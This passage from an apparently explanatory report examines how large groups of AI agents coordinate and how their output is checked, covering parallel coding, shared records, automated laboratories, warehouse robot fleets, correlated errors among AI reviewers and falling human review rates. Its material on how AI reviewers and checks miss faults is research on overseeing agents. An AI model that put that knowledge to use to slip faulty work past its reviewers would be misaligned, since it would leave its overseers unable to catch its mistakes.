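An independent study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), found much smaller benefits from parallel work. It compared a single agent with one that could delegate to helpers, and had both build whole programs. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by one to five percentage points, for 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The teams' code had more files and shorter functions, which seemed to help on some hard tasks but could break a program whose parts depended closely on each other. These findings are compatible with Cursor's results, because Cursor compared two groups of agents and published no score for a single agent.

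### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's 16 agents used much simpler tools to keep their work consistent. Their task was to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and claimed a task by creating a text file. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' latest changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared version and deleted its claim. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but that the agents could resolve them. One agent's job was to combine duplicate code.

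This worked while there were many different failing tests, since each agent could choose its own. When the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to compile it. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

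Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its selection correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again until it found the faulty ones. Suppose the new compiler miscompiles 10 of 1,000 files. A random selection of 100 contains one of these on average, so agents with different selections would mostly work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and the agents had to search further to find those pairs.

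The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code, cost just under $20,000 and could build a working Linux for three families of processor. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were unreliable. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisation switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, even after Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes. The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Like Cursor, Carlini had excellent tests. He could also compare his compiler against GCC, and most projects have no finished product to compare against.

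### Records that are not code

Code is unusually easy to share because agents can copy it freely, restore any old version, and catch many mistakes with a compiler. A customer database or a calendar has no compiler to detect when something an agent's work depends on has changed.

Version checks carry over best to AI agents. Many databases already offer them, as does HTTP, the protocol browsers use. Khan (2026) tested them in *S-Bus* on records written by language-model agents. Khan's system and two ordinary databases together refused 427,308 conflicting writes and allowed no silent overwrites. In a planning exercise, 590 of 639 writes relied on outdated information without the checks, compared with none of 638 with them.

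The checks didn't always improve the result. When each agent had its own record and only read the others, a language model judged the work coherent whether or not the agents had used outdated information. When all the agents wrote one text, 100% of the results contradicted themselves with the checks, compared with 86% without them. Unchecked agents had overwritten much of each other's work, including some of the contradictions. It is therefore better for one editor to write a shared text using everyone else's contributions. A service also can't track everything an agent relies on. In one of Khan's tests, it could detect only 26% of the information that agents used in a single step, because the rest was already in their contexts.

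Some databases merge changes automatically instead of refusing them. *Position* (2026), which calls for better control of agents working at the same time, points out that this can break rules that span several records. Suppose a shop has one bicycle left and two agents each sell it to a different customer. The database merges both sales, and the stock falls to minus one.

Separate copies don't work for a live system such as the cluster, which can't be duplicated and merged. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to handle such systems with notifications. It gives the agents an order in advance but lets them all work at once. When an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which repairs only what the change affects. Each tool also stores a way to undo its action, in case changes arrive in the wrong order. In the cluster case,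 B corrected its trial copy with one command, and the job took 32.8 seconds, about as long as with no coordination.

Over the ten cases, this method was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 15% more tokens. In five of 100 trials, an agent wrongly decided that a change didn't affect it. The method still did far better than no coordination, which succeeded in 13% of trials, but each case involved only two agents, and nobody has shown that the method works with hundreds.

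An email or a payment can't be undone, so CoAgent holds it back until every agent earlier in the order has finished. In a group of 1,000, one slow agent near the front could delay almost every payment. An operator can reduce these delays by giving each customer's records a separate order, so agents wait only for others working on the same customer.

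## Acting through robots and laboratories

Physical effectors, such as laboratory instruments and robots, limit a group of agents in several ways. Mistakes are harder to undo. An operator can restore yesterday's version of a file that agents spoil, but if they heat a sample to the wrong temperature, someone has to make a new one. The equipment is expensive, so a thousand agents may have to share one incubator. A reaction or a journey takes the same time however fast the agent that ordered it can think. Space also limits how many robots can work in one place, whereas a server can open another sandbox in seconds.

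### Choosing what to test

If a group of agents proposes 1,000 experiments an hour and the laboratory can run 40, adding agents would only lengthen the queue, unless they help choose better experiments.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 experiments whose true values follow a bell curve, and rank them with a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with true value. The top 40 will be, on average, 1.08 standard deviations better than 40 picked at random. Choosing the top 40 from 2,000 proposals would increase this advantage to 1.21, while keeping 1,000 proposals and improving the correlation to 0.6 would increase it to 1.29. An operator with spare agents may gain more by having them criticise and simulate existing proposals than write new ones, if this makes the ranking more accurate.

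Slow experiments also delay the agents' learning. If each one has to incubate for 20 hours, 800 are in progress at once, and agents must choose the next experiment without those results. When each round depends on the last, the agents can complete at most eight rounds a week, however many agents there are. Smaller experiments can shorten the wait. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026) describes PoLARIS, an automated laboratory that makes light-emitting materials in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and used the results to adjust the recipe.

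Laboratories already have more ideas than they can test. An AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of those amino acids for testing, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*.

### From a plan to an instrument

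The most detailed public account of how an agent's plan becomes an experiment comes from Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston that belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Each experiment went through five stages:

1. GPT-5 wrote a file describing one plate, a plastic tray with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 different mixtures, each in four wells, along with samples for comparison.
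2. A program checked the file for the right layout, enough repeats, reagents that were in stock and volumes that the machines could dispense.
3. Other software turned the file into instructions for the instruments, using procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written.
4. The laboratory's control software scheduled the work alongside other jobs. Robotic arms and a track moved the plate between machines that filled the wells, incubated them and measured how brightly they glowed, which showed how much protein they contained.
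5. Software calculated the amount of protein in each mixture and sent the results back to GPT-5.

The checks rejected so many designs that the team asked GPT-5 for twice the number needed. But a design can pass a format check and still be useless. In one plate, GPT-5 incorrectly converted nanolitres to microlitres, so every well received only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. The team found only two such faults in 480 plates, which is a good record, though a fault that only weakened an experiment would have been harder to notice.

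A language model can also check instructions. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built AutoLabs, a team of agents that writes instructions for a robot that mixes, heats and filters chemicals. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* explains that a scientist and an engineer can otherwise spend weeks translating one experiment into steps for the robot. A language model checks AutoLabs' draft against a checklist that includes units, waiting times and transfers between plates, and can repeat the check several times. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that checks without a checklist were better at catching wrong amounts of chemicals but sometimes added unnecessary water.

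The final version's instructions always loaded correctly for four of five test experiments, but the robot fully carried out only two of the five. A person reviews the instructions before the robot starts.

### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Smith and colleagues wanted to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells. The method mixes DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), salts, sugars and other reagents. GPT-5 chose the reagents and their amounts in six rounds over six months.

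| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the paper with the previous record, and better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide by human experts for choosing among designs |

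The best mixture made a gram of a standard test protein for $422, compared with the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford University laboratory set that record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The magazine says the project took two months, but that covers only the last three rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. The paper gives the same totals but attributes 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures to the six rounds.

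The $422 figure comes from small tubes, where people repeated the best experiments by hand and reactions get more oxygen than in the automated plates. In the plates, the same mixture made 0.29 grams per litre, little more than the previous record's 0.25. Another mixture, which cost $430 per gram in tubes, made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, although its results varied widely.

GPT-5 also wasn't responsible for all of the saving. DNA and lysate accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the record mixture. The new study's standard procedure used less of both, and GPT-5 did not choose those amounts. Getting more protein from less lysate still required a good mixture, but the staff had also improved the lysate and the DNA. Nobody ran the later rounds without GPT-5, so the study can't separate these effects. The gain also may not carry over to other proteins. With one of the best mixtures, only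 six of twelve other proteins were visible in a standard test.

Besides loading the machines, staff bought the reagents that GPT-5 suggested, wrote all the instrument procedures and tested the best mixtures by hand. In the first round, repeats of the same mixture sometimes varied by more than 40%, and staff changed several stock solutions to make the robots' dispensing more accurate.

The study includes a small test of whether AI criticism improves the choice of experiments. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, scored the designs. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs continued to fall in the next two rounds, when the team used no scores, so the researchers couldn't tell whether higher-scoring designs were better. An operator shouldn't assume that a critic can rank experiments until it has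 predicted some real results.

### AutoDNA and its shared instruments

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is probably the most advanced laboratory of 2026 in which several agents share many instruments. *Nature* published the work on 4 November, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026). *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier and more detailed account.

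The system has six kinds of agent. One plans the experiment, with help from others that search the literature, suggest improvements and check which reagents are available. A fifth writes the code, and a sixth schedules it, runs it and reports the results to the planner. The agents control each instrument through a short list of commands described in plain language. A thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools samples, has one command to set the temperature and one to start. With these lists, the coding agent wrote working code that closed the tubes before heating, whereas without them it produced only vague outlines that no machine could run. It also noticed that it had left out a step, without which the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

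The coding agent writes code as if it had every instrument to itself, and the scheduling agent resolves conflicts. In one test, three users requested different experiments at once, and two of the experiments needed the same heater. The coding agent rewrote one of them to use the thermal cycler, which can also hold a steady temperature. Running all three together took 304 minutes, compared with 473 minutes one after another. The heater was in use 79% of the time instead of 55%.

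Similar experiments gained more. The system merged several versions of one procedure so that a multi-tip pipette could fill their tubes together, which cut the time from 1,435 to 399 minutes, a 3.6-fold speedup. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports a 3.2-fold speedup for the published version. Wu and colleagues compared AutoDNA with running the experiments one at a time, but a competent laboratory manager would also have overlapped them.

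In the longest test, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back correctly. This took 163 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, about one step a minute, and people only refilled the reagents. In the published version, the full cycle took 11,382 steps. Runs this long need very reliable machines. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing and nothing could repair a failure, a 9,365-step run would finish only 39% of the time. A single success is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

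### Why robots are hard to route

Coordinating a fleet of warehouse robots means deciding which robot should do each job and how each robot can get there without hitting or blocking another. Sending the nearest robot to a job can make the fleet travel farther overall. Suppose robot A is one metre from job 1 and two metres from job 2, while robot B is two metres from job 1 and five from job 2. If A takes job 1 and B takes job 2, they travel six metres in total, but if they swap jobs, they travel four.

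A method from the 1950s can find the best way to assign one job to each robot without trying every possibility, of which there are 3.6 million for ten robots and ten jobs. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of robots, which is manageable even for a thousand. The problem becomes much harder when each robot has a series of jobs, or when the length of one robot's journey depends on where the others are going.

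That dependence makes route planning difficult. At each moment a robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, turn round or wait. Ten robots have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and 100 robots have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Clever methods can ignore most of the combinations, but in 2013 Jingjin Yu and Steven LaValle proved that finding the quickest set of routes is NP-hard. This means no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

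One exact method, conflict-based search, first plans each robot's route as if it were alone. When two routes collide, it tries two repairs, keeping either the first or the second robot out of the square where they collide at that moment. Each repair can cause another collision with two possible repairs of its own, so a chain of 20 collisions can lead to about a million plans. Large fleets use a simpler method, prioritised planning, in which the first robot chooses its route freely and each later one treats the earlier robots as moving obstacles. A thousand robots then need only a thousand searches, but the last robots may face long detours or have no route at all.

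Real robots also need time to speed up, slow down and turn. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics division, notes that many of the best planning methods work well on simplified robots but struggle when these details matter.

### Amazon's fleet

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had put its millionth robot into service. The robots work at more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,300 per site. Robots in different buildings never have to avoid each other, so the fleet poses hundreds of separate coordination problems. A central system assigns jobs such as carrying a shelf to a worker or dropping a parcel into the right chute. The robots don't need language models to do these jobs.

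DeepFleet is a set of four AI models that predict how the robots on a warehouse floor will move. Amazon trained them on records from hundreds of thousands of robots and tested them on seven days of traffic at seven floors that were not in the training data. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of movement. The best one used only the surroundings of each robot, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and its estimate of how much the robots delayed each other was off by 3.4%. A model about nine times as large that treated the whole floor as an image was off by 187%. The models differed in size and training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a robot's movements depend mostly on what is close to it.

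Amazon announced that DeepFleet would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. More than a year later, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reported that the company says it has achieved that cut. The DeepFleet paper doesn't confirm this gain, because it tests predictions and describes traffic control as a future use. A 10% cut is plausible if robots used to spend at least a tenth of their travel time waiting for each other or taking needless detours.

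If a warehouse robot spends 60% of its time travelling and the rest loading, unloading and charging, a 10% cut in travel time lets it make only about 6% more trips. Even then, the warehouse may not ship more parcels if the people who pick items from the shelves are already working as fast as they can.

The workers' pace also matters for safety. Infobae cites a US Senate inquiry that found 30% more injuries at Amazon's warehouses than the industry average in 2023. A coalition of trade unions had earlier found higher injury rates at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. Neither finding proves that robots caused the injuries, but an operator who measures only the robots' travel time would miss such injuries.

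### A thousand robots with no planner

Robots can avoid the planning problem by following simple rules about their neighbours. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard University had 1,024 robots, called Kilobots, arrange themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K. Each robot was about three centimetres wide, moved on vibrating legs at roughly a centimetre a second and could exchange infrared signals only with nearby robots.

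Every robot had the same program and a picture of the shape, and four robots marked the starting point. Each of the others worked out how many robots away from the start it was by adding one to the lowest number among its neighbours. Robots at the outer edge of the group then began to move, staying close to that edge. Each moving robot estimated its position from its distance to robots that had already settled. Once inside the shape, it stopped when it was about to leave or when it reached the settled robots.

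No robot had the positions of all the others, and each robot's computation hardly depended on the size of the group. But forming a shape took about 12 hours, or 42 seconds per robot. Only robots at the edge could set off, and a slow robot delayed all those behind it. Some shapes were also slightly warped because small position errors added up.

The rules suit jobs that need many simple machines and have no deadline. They would work poorly in a warehouse, where orders change from minute to minute and somebody has to decide which are urgent.

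### Robots that take instructions in words

Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024) was an early attempt to direct a fleet of robots with language models. One model described each robot's surroundings from camera images. Another suggested tasks, and the robot tried one either by itself or with a person steering it. More than 20 robots worked in several buildings and recorded 77,000 attempts. Each person supervised three to five robots at a time. Because the aim was to collect varied training data, even a failed attempt could be useful, unlike a failed attempt by a robot that delivers orders.

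Later research has concentrated on making single robots more skilful. Vision-language-action models take in images and an instruction and produce movements directly. In February 2025, the humanoid robot company Figure showed two of its robots putting away groceries together using one such model, Helix. The DeepFleet paper describes this line of research as mainly about handling objects or systems with few robots.

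Amazon may be the first company to let workers direct a large robot fleet with spoken or written instructions. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* describes a new version of Proteus, a robot that moves heavy carts. A worker will be able to tell it what needs doing, and it will work out the priority, route and timing. Amazon plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. The current version works at 25 sites in the United States, but only in loading areas. Plain language makes a robot easier to direct, but a hundred robots that share aisles and set their own priorities would still need a way to resolve conflicts.

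### What money can change

Of these systems, only Amazon's fleet does everyday work on a large scale. Ginkgo's laboratory also serves other users, but the GPT-5 project was a research study. AutoDNA, AutoLabs, AutoRT and the Kilobots are demonstrations. PNNL was still building its network of automated laboratories in March 2026, according to its *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026).

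Demonstrations can also be overstated. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* notes that a 2023 paper on an automated laboratory called the A-Lab reported dozens of new materials, but had to be corrected after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

Some of the obstacles to wider use are physical, while others would shrink with more spending:

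| Limit | What spending can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction takes 20 hours | More incubators can run more reactions at once | The next round still has to wait for the results |
| Robots block each other | Wider aisles, or more buildings | Two robots still can't use the same spot |
| People prepare reagents and load plates | More staff, or machines that do the loading | Somebody has to deal with spills and faulty supplies |
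| A mistake ruins a sample | Spare samples, or a rehearsal with water | The lost hours |
| Setting up an experiment takes weeks | Better software and simpler instrument commands | Unfamiliar experiments still need an expert |

Money can ease some limits on acting through robots, such as the number of robots available. Infobae reports that Amazon is building robot factories in Texas and Indiana and expects to more than double its number of robotic arms this year.

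The GPT-5 project took six months, but its six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation if all the plates in each round had incubated together for 20 hours. Much of the difference presumably went on preparing materials, running plates in batches, improving the procedures and waiting for busy machines. When the laboratory was crowded, plates that should have incubated for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30, so a shortage of machines could change the experiment as well as delay it.

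An operator can do the same calculation before adding agents. If unavoidable waiting is only a small part of the total time, another incubator or technician will probably speed up the work more than another hundred agents. If it is most of the total, agents can help only by finding the answer in fewer rounds.

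## Checking and using what the agents produce

Whether agents write code, order experiments or process invoices, someone has to check which results are good enough to use. Suppose each task independently has a 1% chance of containing a fault. A thousand tasks then contain ten faults on average, and the chance that they contain none is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults reduces each task's chance of a fault to 0.1%. One fault then remains on average, and the chance that none remain is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

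The average number of faults left after review is the number of tasks, times the fault rate, times the share of faults the reviewer misses. With 1,000 tasks, a 1% fault rate and a reviewer who catches 90% of faults, an average of one fault remains. With 10,000 tasks, ten remain. To get back to one, the reviewer would have to catch 99% of faults, or the agents would have to make a tenth as many mistakes. An operator can start ten times as many agents in an afternoon, but reviewing rarely improves that fast.

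Review also takes time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 tasks would take one person more than four working weeks. An automatic reviewer is faster, but it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound tasks, it raises about 50 false alarms alongside the nine real faults it catches, and someone has to check all 59 flagged tasks.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

A second reviewer who also catches 90% would leave only 0.1 faults on average, provided that its misses had nothing to do with the first reviewer's. Copies of one model don't meet that condition. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

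share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (m = 10%), 1% of faults get past two independent reviewers, and 10% get past two that always agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' misses, both miss the same 5.5% of faults. In the example, an average of 0.55 faults then remain, and the chance that none remain is 58%, compared with 90% for independent reviewers.

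Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Using another company's model as a reviewer therefore does not guarantee an independent check. The models tested are now old, but the link between accuracy and agreement gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

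Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

Evidence from code review is closer to an operator's problem. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models review 265 real changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each containing a security flaw. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the weakest found 32.5%. Four of the models found about three quarters each. All eight missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one, even if the other four models had all been as weak as the weakest. Some flaws are hard for anyone to see, and the projects' own checks had also missed these flaws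 when the changes were accepted.

An operator can use the overlap between two reviewers to estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so if the two are independent, its 15 faults are probably about half of all the faults, or 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain. Copies of one model tend to miss the same faults, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

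### Changing what the reviewer sees

A copy of the same model can still be a useful reviewer. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has its review agent check Devin's work. According to *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it shares no context with the coding agent and starts with only the change, looking up whatever else it needs.

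This is consistent with the evidence of shared mistakes. A fresh copy can catch errors caused by the coding agent's crowded context, but it's less likely to catch errors caused by the model's training. Yan gives no figures for false alarms or for bugs that both agents missed, and his company sells the product.

Cursor tried giving some reviewers the worker's full transcript, others only its output, and others only the codebase. It also varied the reviewers' models and personalities. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but that combining different kinds helped. He suspects that this contributed a lot to the quality of the SQLite runs, though he gives no measurements. Each kind of input presumably has its own weakness. For example, the transcript may show that a worker skipped a test, but it also contains the worker's reasons for thinking that the code is correct,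 which may persuade the reviewer.

A reviewer also needs a separate specification to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without one, a reviewer can only check code against itself, not against what people wanted. If an agent misunderstands a request for monthly invoices and writes a tidy program for weekly ones, a reviewer that sees only the program has no reason to object.

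### Five ways to check

| Method | What it compares the work with | How a fault gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Expected results for chosen inputs | Nobody tested that case, or the test is wrong |
| Formal proof | A precise statement | The statement isn't what people meant |
| Reviewing agent | The instructions and the model's own knowledge | The reviewer shares the author's mistake |
| Voting | Other answers to the same question | Most voters make the same mistake |
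| Human review | A person's understanding of the purpose | The person is rushed, or can't follow the work |

Tests take few resources to rerun, so they should usually be the first check. But agents often write both the tests and the code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that wrong tests tended to recur on the same problems, though its records don't show whether the errors were identical. Tests from an outside source are safer, especially if the agents can't see them.

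Formal proof is possible only when someone can state exactly what would count as correct, as in the Navier–Stokes problem, and few office tasks can be specified that precisely.

**Reviewing agents** have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, where each change contained a bug that people had confirmed. Claude Opus 5 described the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Bugs that human reviewers had missed were also harder for Opus 5. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had found before accepting the change, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered later.

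The agents did considerably worse on 800 changes from a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the wider project. They also missed more bugs in large changes. Using several agents improved results by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Instructing agents to explore the code more thoroughly improved results by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. The test measures whether agents find a known bug and doesn't count false alarms.

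A report can also point to the right file but explain the flaw wrongly, as happened in 68% of the misses in the security test by Yang, Yang and colleagues. A developer in a hurry might then fix the reported problem and leave the real one. Specialised tools weren't always better. OpenAI's security reviewer had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model in the company's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's had a rate 7.7 points higher on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

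**Voting** works well when voters make mistakes independently. If 15 models each had an 80% chance of being right and erred independently, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 real models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

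Voters are more useful if they look at different evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while a check that used independent sources approved 22.9%. A stricter check approves fewer proposals of every kind, so an operator who tries this should also count the safe ones it rejects.

**Human review** is the scarcest kind of review, and adding an AI review doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on it. In an experiment that Yang, He and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews took just as long and found more minor problems but no more serious ones. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to particular places in the code. For important work, a person should probably read the change before reading the AI review.

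### Why teams of agents fail

Knowing how teams of agents usually fail helps an operator decide what to check. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify these failures. The researchers developed their categories from 150 records of runs, with human experts labelling the failures. The experts' agreement was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

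The result was 14 types of failure in three categories: poor system design, such as unclear tasks or roles; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it; and poor verification, where a check is missing, incomplete or wrong. The categories overlap because a fault from either of the first two reaches the user only if verification also fails. Counting the failures in each category therefore doesn't show which one an operator should fix first.

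The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old, but verification is still a problem. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same categories to more than 1,600 failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. On software repair tasks, verification failures remained common under every arrangement. When the system chose the timing of the advice, the agent often ignored it. An operator who adds a reviewer should therefore check that the workers act on the reviewer's reports.

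Other studies have found gaps in the classification. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub while building and maintaining such systems. About 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14. This figure is rough, because when the researchers examined 50 cases individually, they reached the same conclusion as the general comparison in only 36. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the original records for one kind of fault that arises when agents share data, and found none. This doesn't mean that such faults are rare, because the records consist mainly of conversations and tool calls and seldom show several agents changing the same data at once.

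### What happened to review at one company

When agents produce more than people can check, an organisation can slow the agents down, hire reviewers or review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

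| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew 3.1-fold, the number without human review rose about ninefold.

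Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes within two weeks, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and the researchers had no data on service failures or on whether the code became harder to maintain.

The 2.09 also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because developers chose when to start using the tools and other things changed at the company over the same period. He and colleagues reached a more cautious estimate of 1.46 by comparing each developer's output before and after, and with that of coworkers in the same months. The developers don't seem to have met the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Spending on the main AI tool rose much faster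 than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, it went from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose about twelvefold.

The loss of human review may be greater where people run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but the rate was below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents. Only about 50% of those people's work was reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can explain only part of the difference.

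### More activity than results

After a pull request is merged, there is still work to do before anyone uses the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. This suggests that much of the extra work is held up or absorbed between writing code and releasing it. That work isn't necessarily wasted, because a release can contain more changes than before. The gap may also be smaller than these figures suggest, since 180% is the top of a range.

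The gap is much wider in the OpenAI figures that Naam cites, where 124 times the tokens per researcher went with 1.6 times the experiments, or nearly 80 times as many tokens per experiment. This is good evidence that token use is a poor measure of research output, but weak evidence about how much the agents contributed. Experiments at an AI company also need scarce chips, so their number might have risen slowly however capable the agents were. Some of the tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments, and a count of experiments doesn't measure how much researchers learned from them.

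### Matching the number of agents to the checking

An operator can work backwards from the amount of work that people can check.

1. Measure how good the checking is. Put 50 known faults into copies of ordinary work and see how many the reviewers find. Count the false alarms too.
2. Sort the tasks by what a fault would cost. If a task has a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $50,000, a review that catches 90% of faults saves $900 on average, and is well worth $50. If the fault would cost $100, the same review saves $1.80.
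3. Decide what share of each group people will read. Suppose they read every high-risk task, 20% of the medium-risk ones and 2% of the low-risk ones. If these groups make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the work, people read 17.2% of it. Automatic checks cover everything.
4. Calculate how many agents this allows. Two reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews of 20 minutes can do 180 a week, which is enough for about 1,050 tasks. If they send back a quarter of the work and have to read it again each time, the limit is about 785. At 20 tasks per agent per week, the operator can use 39 agents.
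5. Choose the low-risk sample at random. If reviewers find no faults in 300 random tasks, the fault rate is probably below 1%, or 1.1% if they catch only 90% of faults. In the example, a 2% sample contains only about nine low-risk tasks a week, so it would take more than seven months to reach 300. It is better to start with a larger sample and reduce it once the results are good.
6. Stop handing out new tasks when the queue for review exceeds a fixed limit, such as two days' work. Otherwise the agents will build on results that nobody has checked.
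7. Count accepted results, meaning those that people are still using a month later without having had to reverse or repair them. Divide the number by the total cost and by the hours of review. If doubling the number of agents doubles the pull requests but leaves the number of accepted results unchanged, go back to the smaller group.

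## Supervising more agents than people can watch

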